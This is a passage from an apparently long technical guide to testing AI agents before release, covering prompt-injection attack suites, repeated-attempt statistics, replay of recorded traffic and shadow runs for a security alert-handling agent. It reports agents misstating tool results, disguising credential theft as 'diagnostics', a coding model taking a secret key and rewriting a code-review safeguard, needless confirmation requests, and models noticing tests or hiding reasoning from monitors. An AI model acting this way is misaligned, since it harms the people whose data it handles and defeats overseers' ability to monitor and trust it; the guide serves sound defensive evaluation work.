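|---|---|---|
| Clean alerts handled correctly | 180 | 180 |
| Attacked alerts handled correctly | 172 | 60 |
| Attacks that reached their goal | 4 | 0 |

Version B stops work whenever it sees a suspicious instruction. It has the lower attack success rate, but an intruder could stop it from investigating by adding such an instruction to their own login. If it passes those alerts to analysts, an attacker could still flood the analysts' queue. Of the three measures, only utility under attack shows this weakness.

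The team also has to check that the agent can do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo runs each attacker goal by itself as an ordinary request. If the agent cannot export a file when its user asks, a failed attempt to steal that file does not show that the agent resisted the attack. An upgrade that fixes the export tool could also make the attack work.

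### Fixed lists, automated search and human attackers

A fixed list of attacks is cheap and repeatable, so a team can run it after every edit to catch old weaknesses that have returned. Automated search tries many variations and builds on those that work. Human testers cost more, but Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that they consistently outperform automated systems at finding inventive attacks. A team can reasonably use automated search on each release and human testers before the agent gains a new kind of authority.

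Testing a new model against an old list of attacks can make it look much safer than it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, shows this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of AgentDojo's office cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for that model, using some of the tasks to develop them and different tasks to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so they did not depend on one set of tasks. The model is long out of date, but the reason for the gap still applies. Developers can fix the weaknesses on a public list, while attackers look for those that remain.

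A team should build its list from successful attacks on strong models, because these are more likely to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

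The organisers' published attacks are a poor choice for this purpose. All 95 succeeded against Qwen and failed against every closed model, so a team testing one of those closed models would learn almost nothing from them.

Human and automated attackers should also know which defences they face. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops a given attack but fails against one designed to bypass it. If the account-alert agent relies on a filter for suspicious user names, testers need to attack the agent and the filter together. They can count a scenario as broken if any of their attacks succeeds, which simulates an attacker who picks the best method for each target.

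### How ASEval generates and scores attacks

Writing realistic attacks by hand takes a long time. Ma, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ASEval*, automated most of the work for the always-on agent OpenClaw. Their process has four steps:

1. Three language models write harmless conversations of several turns, each with the files and tools the task needs. The conversations cover six kinds of work, such as system administration and document review.
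2. Software checks that each set-up runs, and a model removes near-duplicates.
3. One of those three models, Claude Opus 4.5, adds an attack to the user's messages, to what the tools return, or to both.
4. The agent works through the case in a fresh container, and a model judge reads the complete trace.

This produced 742 harmless conversations and 1,512 attacked ones. About half of the attacks used methods already known from chatbots. The rest exploited features of agents by splitting a harmful goal across turns, planting it in files or memory, or hiding it among legitimate steps. The older methods caused the intended harm at least once in three runs in an average of 22.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for the agent-specific methods.

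The judge gives one of four verdicts: the agent carried out the harmful action, refused, avoided it without refusing, or asked the user for clarification. Only the first counts as a success for the attacker. A separate score from 1 to 5 covers any other unsafe behaviour, since an agent can resist the intended attack and still do something dangerous.

The whole trace needs to be read because the final reply can be misleading. In one case, ten of 11 agents sent credentials to an outside server but said in their replies only that they had submitted diagnostics. The judge agreed well with a human about whether the harm had occurred, differing on seven of 200 traces. However, the judge was also Claude Opus 4.5, which might have the same blind spots in both roles. ASEval measures usefulness only on the harmless conversations, so it would not show whether an agent abandons its real task under attack.

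Ma and colleagues ran each case three times to separate occasional failures from reliable ones. For the agent-specific attacks, 21.8% of cases failed in all three runs. They then used those attacks to compare two versions of OpenClaw. The newer one isolated the agent's workspace more tightly and marked tool outputs as untrusted:

| Model and measure | v2026.3.12 | v2026.4.11 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash: harm in at least one of three runs | 60.5% | 56.5% |
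| DeepSeek-V4-Flash: harm in all three runs | 25.7% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B: harm in at least one of three runs | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B: harm in all three runs | 43.7% | 46.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that changes to the platform help only if the model already has some security awareness. The evidence for this is thin because they compared only two models. The older version's figures in their main results also differ from those in this comparison by up to 2.3 points, so changes of one to three points may be noise. The safer conclusion is that most of the attacks still worked after the upgrade. Marking tool outputs as untrusted could not have stopped attacks that arrived in the user's own messages.

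### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Repeated attacks add up in the same way as the steps of a long task. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Fifty attempts is a modest assumption for the account-alert agent, because an attacker can generate failed logins with almost no effort. To keep the chance over 50 attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

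Measured results often rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for two recent models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan's strong attacks on an earlier model. VentureBeat reports on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. CAISI repeated attacks with five different goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

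| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. Comparisons within a single test are fairer. In one test, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

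The formula gives too high a figure here, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 50 and never succeed in the other 49. The chance of at least one success, averaged over all 50 scenarios, is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 1,000. The competition had a similar pattern. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. If those attempts had been independent and spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack, but only 13 did.

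The formula's estimate can also be too low, because real attackers can learn from each failure and rewrite the attack. Their chance of success is then higher on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, as the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests suggests. Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who finds one working text could use it against every company that runs the same agent.

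For these reasons, a team should measure repeated attempts directly, using the number of attempts in the threat model, and report results per attempt and per scenario. It can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If the company blocks a source after five suspicious logins and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the formula gives a 9.6% chance that at least one succeeds, although an attacker with many sources can start again from another.

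### Putting attack results into the gate

CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom, and the 57% average concealed large differences between them. A team can instead give each goal a weight for severity and multiply it by the success rate. In this invented example, the weights are relative to the harm of one wrongly ended session:

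| Attacker's goal | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a colleague's session | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Disable a colleague's account | 20 | 1% | 1% |
| Send alert records to an outsider | 500 | 0% | 0.2% |
| **Average success rate** | | **3.7%** | **0.7%** |
| **Severity-weighted total** | | **0.30** | **1.21** |

Version B has a fifth of the average success rate but four times the weighted harm. If Version A's zero comes from 300 independent scenarios, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would add 5 to the weighted total. The most severe goals therefore need the most tests, and their hard limits still apply whatever the total is.

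Some attacks cause harm long after a test would normally end. In another of Ma and colleagues' cases, a user asked the agent to read a document and remember its conventions. The document contained a harmful rule about what to include in future paperwork, and all 11 agents saved it. No harm appeared in the next task, so a test that ended there would have passed every agent. When the user later asked for a guide for a new colleague, all of them put passwords and other credentials in it.

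To catch this, testers can plant the hostile text, end the session, and give the agent ordinary tasks in a new one. Matsuoka notes that a planted instruction and the event that activates it may come from different people at different times, so testers should try each alone and then both together. The agent fails the scenario if any later task goes wrong, and the scenario's severity weight should reflect how many tasks the saved rule could affect before someone finds and removes it.

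Rates may also be low partly because the model recognises the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A team can compare runs with and without such remarks, but a difference would not prove that suspicion caused the change in behaviour, because tests that are easier to recognise may also be easier to pass.

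Controls outside the model are less exposed to this problem, so the gate should set one limit on the harmful actions the model attempts and another on those that get through. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5 alone, and in none of 129 browser scenarios once software scanned its inputs and blocked dangerous actions. Even if those scenarios were independent, the true success rate with these controls could be as high as 2.3%.

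A control that only raises an alarm deserves less credit. Ma and colleagues added the Qwen3Guard detector to the agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It flagged 8.1% of the harmful runs that used agent-specific attacks. The share of cases with harm in at least one run fell only from 60.5% to 57.2%, partly because a warning can come too late to stop the action. The detector also flagged 5.2% of harmless conversations, which would mean about 50 false alarms a day for the account-alert agent.

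## Replaying recorded production traffic through a new version

Attack tests use hostile cases, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary work. Replay estimates this rate by running the new version on recorded production inputs. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of such a method, which it calls deployment simulation, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and a longer paper released with it in June.

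### How deployment simulation works

The method has six steps:

1. **Sample past conversations.** Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Software first removes names and other identifying details.
2. **Remove the old reply.** They keep the conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. **Generate a new reply.** The candidate model, the one awaiting release, answers the same message.
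4. **Look for new misbehaviour.** An automated audit searches the new replies for problems that nobody was tracking.
5. **Freeze the graders and forecast.** For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the prompt of a model judge. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
6. **Check the forecast.** After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

For the account-alert agent, a team could take a random sample of last month's 30,000 alerts, hide the current version's actions from the new version, and count how often the new version proposes to disable an innocent person's account. A random sample includes common and rare alerts in their usual proportions, which a hand-written test set seldom does.

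The graders and the rest of the pipeline have to stay fixed because otherwise they could cause a change in the measured rate. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. A team can avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the pipeline that produced each forecast.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is harder to trust than the count of known kinds. When preparing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested a monitor that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor repeatedly read 21 transcripts that people had rated 3, and it rated them at least 3 in 97.6% of those readings. To imitate an unknown problem, the researchers deleted the description of each category from the monitor's instructions. It still rated 95% of the serious cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read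 cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss a new kind of serious misbehaviour that the monitor rated 2.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. The median forecasting error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

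The simulation was compared with an older method, which tests each model on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The older method covered only nine kinds of prohibited content. Across three version changes, the rates for these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the older method in seven. For the change to GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and the older method in two. Three of the older method's six misses involved extremist content, where no model had failed any of the difficult prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. The gap narrowed when smaller changes were included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the older method in 16.

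A much simpler forecast proved harder to beat. It assumes that the new version will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of 20 behaviours but no better overall. These four show how uneven it was:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Forecast | Last version's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
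| Asks for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Presents as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Uses the search tool as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation caught a threefold rise in false claims about tools, which the simple forecast could not have caught. On the last behaviour, known as calculator hacking, the simulation's forecast was 21 times too low. It did better on behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the simple forecast on eight of 11. That is encouraging, but a team doesn't know before release which rates will change. It is therefore reasonable to investigate when the method predicts a large change, but not to release the new version just because a forecast is low.

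The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also weakens the evidence a little. The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The first set did not beat the older prompt-based method by a statistically reliable margin (p = 0.13), but the second set did (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the researchers corrected a mistake in their estimates for the older method, which narrowed the simulation's lead (p = 0.047). Because the correction came so late, they do not count the final figure as confirmation.

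The audit's one success was detecting calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran the audit on a simulation of that release. They describe this as limited evidence because it involves a single, fairly common problem.

### Errors from the environment and errors from changed inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from production, or because people use the new version differently. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations. Write r(A→B) for the rate when version A answers conversations recorded from version B, and r(A) for A's rate in real use. Then:

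forecast ÷ actual rate = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

Only the inputs change in the first bracket, and only the environment changes in the second. The two errors can cancel and make the forecast right by accident, for example if the changed inputs halve the estimate and the changed environment doubles it.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the production system. They have since fixed this.

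A team can measure the error introduced by the replay environment before release by replaying the current version on its own records. Suppose the account-alert agent proposed disabling an account 40 times last month, but only 10 times when the team replays the same alerts through the same version. The replay then misses three-quarters of these proposals, so a low count for the new version would be weak evidence that it makes fewer proposals in production. Replaying both versions in the same environment also helps, as long as the environment distorts their results equally.

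Errors from changed inputs are harder to measure in advance because the new inputs don't exist yet. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but it is still a reason to replay the most recent traffic available.

Gaps in the records also limit what a replay can test. The ChatGPT study left out business customers and every conversation with an attached file. A replay without attachments could not show how the new version handles instructions hidden in them.

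### Why agents are harder to replay

Recorded traffic is harder to replay for an agent than for a chat model, which only returns text. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, and their results depend on outside systems. If the old version searched the last hour of login records and the new one searches the last day, the recording won't contain the results the new version needs. Rebuilding every outside system as it was at the time is rarely practical, and connecting the new version to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

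Williams and colleagues instead had another language model play the part of the tools. They gave this simulator four aids, each of which has a rough equivalent for the account-alert agent:

| Aid | What it provides | Equivalent for the account-alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | The same answer to the same call, and a plausible one to a similar call | The old version's log searches and their results |
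| Matching code | A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands | A snapshot of accounts and sessions at the time of the alert |
| Past tool responses | Examples of what each tool usually returns | Results of searches on other alerts |
| Read-only services | A guide to what a network request would have returned | The staff directory, with changes switched off |

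Replaying the original trace also reproduces past faults, such as a brief service outage. This is useful because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. Replay is less useful when the new version takes very different actions from those in the trace.

Read-only services have two drawbacks. They return current data, so an employee who became an administrator after last month's alert would appear as one when that alert is replayed. They also connect the test environment to real systems, so the isolation checks for workflow tests apply here too.

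To measure realism, the researchers used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. They gave a discriminator, a model based on GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A realistic tool result can still be wrong. The simulator might report that a session had ended when the real tool would have refused the request, and the discriminator would have no basis for flagging the error. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs produced rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use, which is better evidence of the simulation's accuracy than its realism score. That score has also fallen since. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, simulated runs passed as real 42% of the time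 for that model and 42.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The drop may be due to the newer discriminator being better at spotting differences.

### What replay found in coding agents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning a rating of 3 or higher, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%).

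The individual cases are at least as useful as the rates. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another run, it rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into production. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, although most other problems were rarer. A team that saw only the halved total would miss this increase, which could be the most important result for an agent with access to passwords.

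In one case, OpenAI used replay to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' use found an increase of similar size. This supports using replay to compare versions, at least inside the company whose records it uses.

A company launching its first agent has no records to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. It gave useful forecasts for ordinary chat, but errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools. The company would learn more from running its agent on live inputs for a period with actions switched off.

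### Whether models can tell replay from real use

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Replay should reduce the problem because its inputs come from real users.

Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work:

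| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The model identified conventional tests from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it wrongly classified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

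These figures support only the conclusion that GPT-5.2 could not easily tell replayed chats from real ones, not that it behaved identically in both. The errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts show that a replay can look real and still give the wrong rate. A model might also notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The result is weaker for coding agents. In the replay of internal tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives this comparison little weight because several models produced the original traffic, and notes that rates of metagaming were almost identical in simulated and real use. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

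That check depends on the models writing down their suspicions. Transformer notes that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so its true rate of awareness may be higher. OpenAI's misbehaviour monitor also relies on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Before Astra's release, METR (2026) warned that a sharp drop in observed problems might mean that models had learned to evade detection.

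Security teams can partly avoid this difficulty by counting outcomes in the simulator's log, such as requests to disable the payroll account. They still can't tell from the log whether the agent would have made the same requests in real use.

### Rare events and new powers

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The account-alert agent handles 365,000 alerts a year, so even a failure as rare as one in 200,000 would happen about twice a year.

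Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky cases and then correcting for their share of real traffic. Suppose 1% of alerts involve administrators' accounts, and the agent mishandles 0.2% of those and none of the others. A random sample of 3,000 alerts would include about 30 involving administrators, and the agent would probably mishandle none of them. In a sample of 3,000 administrator alerts, it would mishandle about six. Multiplying 0.2% by 1% gives the overall failure rate, one in 50,000. OpenAI has a related tool, LASER, which uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Both approaches require some idea of which cases are risky, and neither can find a failure that no recorded input would trigger.

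Giving an agent new powers creates that kind of failure. If the account-alert agent has only ever written summaries, its records contain no reactions to a lockout or an ended session. Testers can add an account-disabling tool to the replay and see when the agent tries to use it. But once attackers learn that the agent can lock people out, some will trigger alerts on purpose to make it do so, and traffic recorded before the change doesn't include those attempts.

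## Running on live inputs with actions switched off

In a shadow run, the agent receives live inputs instead of the recorded traffic used in replay, and it proposes actions without carrying them out. It therefore faces current attacks, with current data and working read tools. People or an existing system still handle every case, so the team can compare the agent's proposals with the actions actually taken.

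### The procedure

For the account-alert agent, a shadow run could have six steps:

1. **Fix the version and the rules.** The team freezes the agent's model, prompt and tools. Before seeing any results, it sets the pass marks and decides how to judge disagreements.
2. **Copy the input.** Analysts receive each alert as usual, and the agent receives a copy.
3. **Let the agent read.** It searches logs and looks up accounts, using credentials that cannot change anything.
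4. **Intercept every write.** Software outside the model catches each request to end a session, disable an account or close an alert.
5. **Record the proposal.** The trace shows the action, its target, the time, the evidence the agent had read and the result of the permission check.
6. **Compare the results.** Analysts decide without seeing the proposals, and the team compares the two afterwards.

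Interception needs two layers. The first is a wrapper around each tool. While shadow mode is on, the wrapper package documented in Docs.rs' *agent_shadow_mode* records the intended call, such as charging a card, and returns a placeholder without running the real function. But a wrapper, like a permission rule, can miss a route such as a command shell. The second layer is to deny the agent write permission, so that any request that gets past the wrapper fails. To test both layers, the team can send a harmless write to a test account through every route, once with the wrapper on and once with it off. The account's history should show no change either time.

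New permission rules can be tested the same way. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that runs new controls on real requests, without blocking any, until administrators understand the controls' effect.

### What the agent sees after an intercepted write

When the software intercepts a write, it has to either stop the run or give the agent some reply. Suppose an intruder has two open sessions and the agent asks to end the first:

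| Choice | What happens next | How it distorts later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The run ends with the first request | Nobody learns whether the agent would have found the second session, or gone on to disable the account |
| Return a simulated success | The agent treats the first session as closed and continues | The agent never meets a refusal or a timeout, and if it checks its work, the live system still shows the session as open |
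| Continue from the real system's state | The agent learns that nothing has changed yet, and its next search shows the live system | The agent may repeat the request or try something stronger because the session is still open; if an analyst closes the session first, the agent sees the analyst's answer |

Simulated success can also make an agent look more capable than it is. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 40 tasks involving working calendars, email and other applications, then repeated the tasks with two models, replacing real changes with text that described the expected changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.8 to 66.7, and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.7 to 64.6. The gaps were largest in seven of the 80 pairs of runs, where the agent had failed to execute the real task and the simulated version scored 77 points higher on average. Some of the overall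 difference may be due to chance, since the main scores come from one run per task.

A simulator can at least keep its replies consistent. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes one for customer-service agents that fits each tool reply to the conversation and to earlier tool results. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) adds failures that testers can configure. A shadow run could also record that the agent had "ended" a session and show it as closed in the next search. But the intruder is still connected, so the live logs will keep showing activity from that session. The more steps the agent takes after a simulated change, the less its inputs match the real system.

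The team should therefore report the first write in each case separately from later ones. The agent chose the first write using real information, while every later write also depends on the reply the testers chose. The first write may be enough to test whether the agent picks the right session to end. Workflow tests are better for longer sequences because the agent's changes take effect in the isolated copy.

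### Side effects of reading

An agent can disclose data just by reading, even when nobody has planted instructions for it. If it visits a suspicious web address to investigate it, the attacker may control that address and learn that someone is investigating. A query to an outside search service can disclose an employee's name. A prompt injection could also make the agent request a web address that contains a password, and the agent's log would record the request as an ordinary read.

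Opening a file can run code. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tests agents in folders where a planted file has the same name as one of Python's standard components. When an agent uses Python to read a spreadsheet, Python may load the planted file and run its code. Some agents avoided this by running Python in an isolated mode that doesn't load components from the working folder.

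An agent may also open records that it doesn't need. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tested medical agents on tasks that did not require protected patient data. Agents opened such data anyway, and written access policies reduced this but did not stop it. A check on the agent's final answers would miss this because the private data doesn't have to appear in them.

As with replay, the team has to protect the records it keeps. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) warns that logs may keep sensitive prompts for longer than the rules allow. Sending live data to an outside model provider may also break rules on where the data can go or exceed what people agreed to. Qi and colleagues recommend removing personal details from traces and collecting no more than necessary.

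The team can check for each of these effects before the run and repeat the checks during it:

| Effect of reading | Check |
|---|---|
| A query or web request discloses data | Put a unique marker in a test alert and search all outgoing traffic for it; block every destination that is not on an approved list |
| Extra queries slow a live system or use up its request limit | Give the agent its own limit, and compare response times with the agent on and off |
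| A read changes something, such as marking a message as read or using up a one-time link | Read test records and compare their full state before and after |
| Opening a file runs code | Open files in a disposable sandbox without credentials, and record new processes, file changes and connections from outside it |
| The agent opens unnecessary records | Compare the records it opened with a list of those each type of alert requires |
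| Traces keep private data | Put a fake password in a test alert, search the stored traces and backups for it, and confirm that it disappears by the deletion date |

### Judging disagreements

Suppose the agent proposes ending a session, but the analyst has closed the alert as harmless. Counting this as the agent's mistake assumes the analyst was right, and a closed alert is weak evidence of that. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this problem in a system that looks for passwords and keys in code. Developers may close an alert because it was false, but also because they have replaced the password, accepted the risk or need to get on with their work.

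The agent and the analyst may also have had different information. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes agents that help maintain recommendation software, reports that operators sometimes based decisions on an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that the agent had no record of. In security, an analyst might know that an employee is travelling. Giving the agent access to travel bookings could then help more than changing its model. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) distinguishes three cases of mismatch: the agent made a mistake, the test environment misrepresented a real constraint, or the evidence is too ambiguous to decide.

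Blind review helps separate these cases. A reviewer receives the evidence and the two decisions, which are labelled A and B and worded similarly so that the style does not reveal which came from the agent. LiteLLM's *Auto router shadow evaluations* describes an automated version, in which a model judge compares two answers without knowing which system produced them. For security decisions, a person should make the comparison and be free to answer that both are wrong or that the evidence is insufficient.

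Later evidence may settle cases that the reviewer could not. An employee may confirm that the login was theirs, or another investigation may find that the password was stolen. The team should set a waiting period in advance and apply it to every case, since looking for later evidence only when the agent seems wrong would favour the analysts.

Hiding the agent's proposals from analysts matters because analysts may otherwise adopt them. Elastic, a security software company, reports that its own agents' accuracy at judging alerts rose from 60% to 92% after it gave them more context. Accuracy here means agreement with the reason analysts chose when closing each case, and the analysts could see the agents' verdicts first. The agents also read how analysts had closed similar cases in the previous 30 days and were told to treat those choices as the truth. The extra context may explain most of the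 rise, but agreement would also rise if analysts deferred to the agents or the agents copied the analysts' mistakes. Elastic has since added a one-click button that closes a case and marks the AI as correct, which could make the analysts' choices behind later figures even less independent of the agents' verdicts.

A team can measure this influence with an experiment. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) recruited 167 professional analysts and randomly assigned them to review reported emails with or without Microsoft's agent. It examined, among other things, whether seeing the agent's verdict and reasoning changes the errors analysts make.

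Reviewing only disagreements would miss any attack that both the agent and the analysts closed, so the team also needs to sample alerts on which they agreed. Suppose both close 29,000 of the month's 30,000 alerts, and reviewers check 300 of these at random and find no attacks. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of the 29,000, or 290 alerts, could still be attacks, which is nearly as many as the 300 attacks the team expects in a month. A sample of this size can reveal a mistake that the agent and the analysts both make often, but it cannot show that the team knows about every attack. Sampling more heavily from alerts on important accounts would help, as would staging harmless attacks for which the team already knows the correct verdict.

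### What 30 days without an error would establish

The account-alert agent sees 10 real attacks and proposes ending 20 sessions a day, so a 30-day run provides 300 attacks and 600 proposed endings. If the agent makes no errors, the 95% upper bounds are:

missed attacks: 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

wrongful endings: 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.5%

The second rate is a share of proposed endings, not of innocent alerts. At these rates, a year with 3,650 attacks and 7,300 proposed endings would have about 36 missed attacks and 36 wrongly ended sessions. To support a limit of 0.1% on missed attacks, the run would have to continue for about 300 days without an error or any change to the agent.

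Both bounds assume that the cases are independent. With no wrongful endings, all 600 proposals belong to the 300 real attacks, an average of two per attack. If the proposals in each attack are always right or wrong together, the team has only 300 independent results, and the bound on wrongful endings rises to 1.0%. The attacks may also be related. If they came from 20 campaigns, each using one method that the agent either always catches or always misses, the bound on missed attacks would be about 14%.

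The calculation also assumes that the team knows about every attack. If the agent and the analysts both missed another 10, the agent's actual miss rate for the month was 10 in 310, or 3.2%, rather than the recorded zero.

### Shadow and parallel runs in practice

Published shadow runs of language-model agents are rare, and some studies that resemble them tested something else. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, report a 22-day deployment at a large logistics company. Their system recommended whether to approve or reject appeals about liability for damaged parcels, and human auditors still reviewed every case. The paper gives a total of 3,349 cases, but these come from three sets, and only the last set dates from within the 22 days:

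| Set of cases | Number | System's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything | Share of rejections the system found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules | 993 | 79.6% | 74.6% | 39% |
| Collected just before the 22 days | 1,462 | 77.3% | 76.6% | 29% |
| From a week during the 22 days | 894 | 76.8% | 74.6% | 34% |

The middle set is the fairest test because the developers did not use it to adjust the rules. On that set, the system beat a policy of approving every appeal by only 0.7 percentage points, and it missed most of the appeals that auditors rejected.

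The system also had little in common with a language-model agent. A model had helped draft its first rules, but the deployed version was 1,193 lines of ordinary code that never called a model or chose its own steps. The language-model system it replaced scored 72.7% on the first set, slightly less than approving every case would have scored. When Zha and colleagues let a model decide the unclear cases, accuracy fell on all three sets, and wrongful rejections in the middle set rose from 59 to 140.

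The deployment resembled a shadow run mainly in that people kept the final decision. It was not a strict one, because auditors saw each recommendation before deciding. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy figures and propose a study in which auditors decide without seeing the system's answer.

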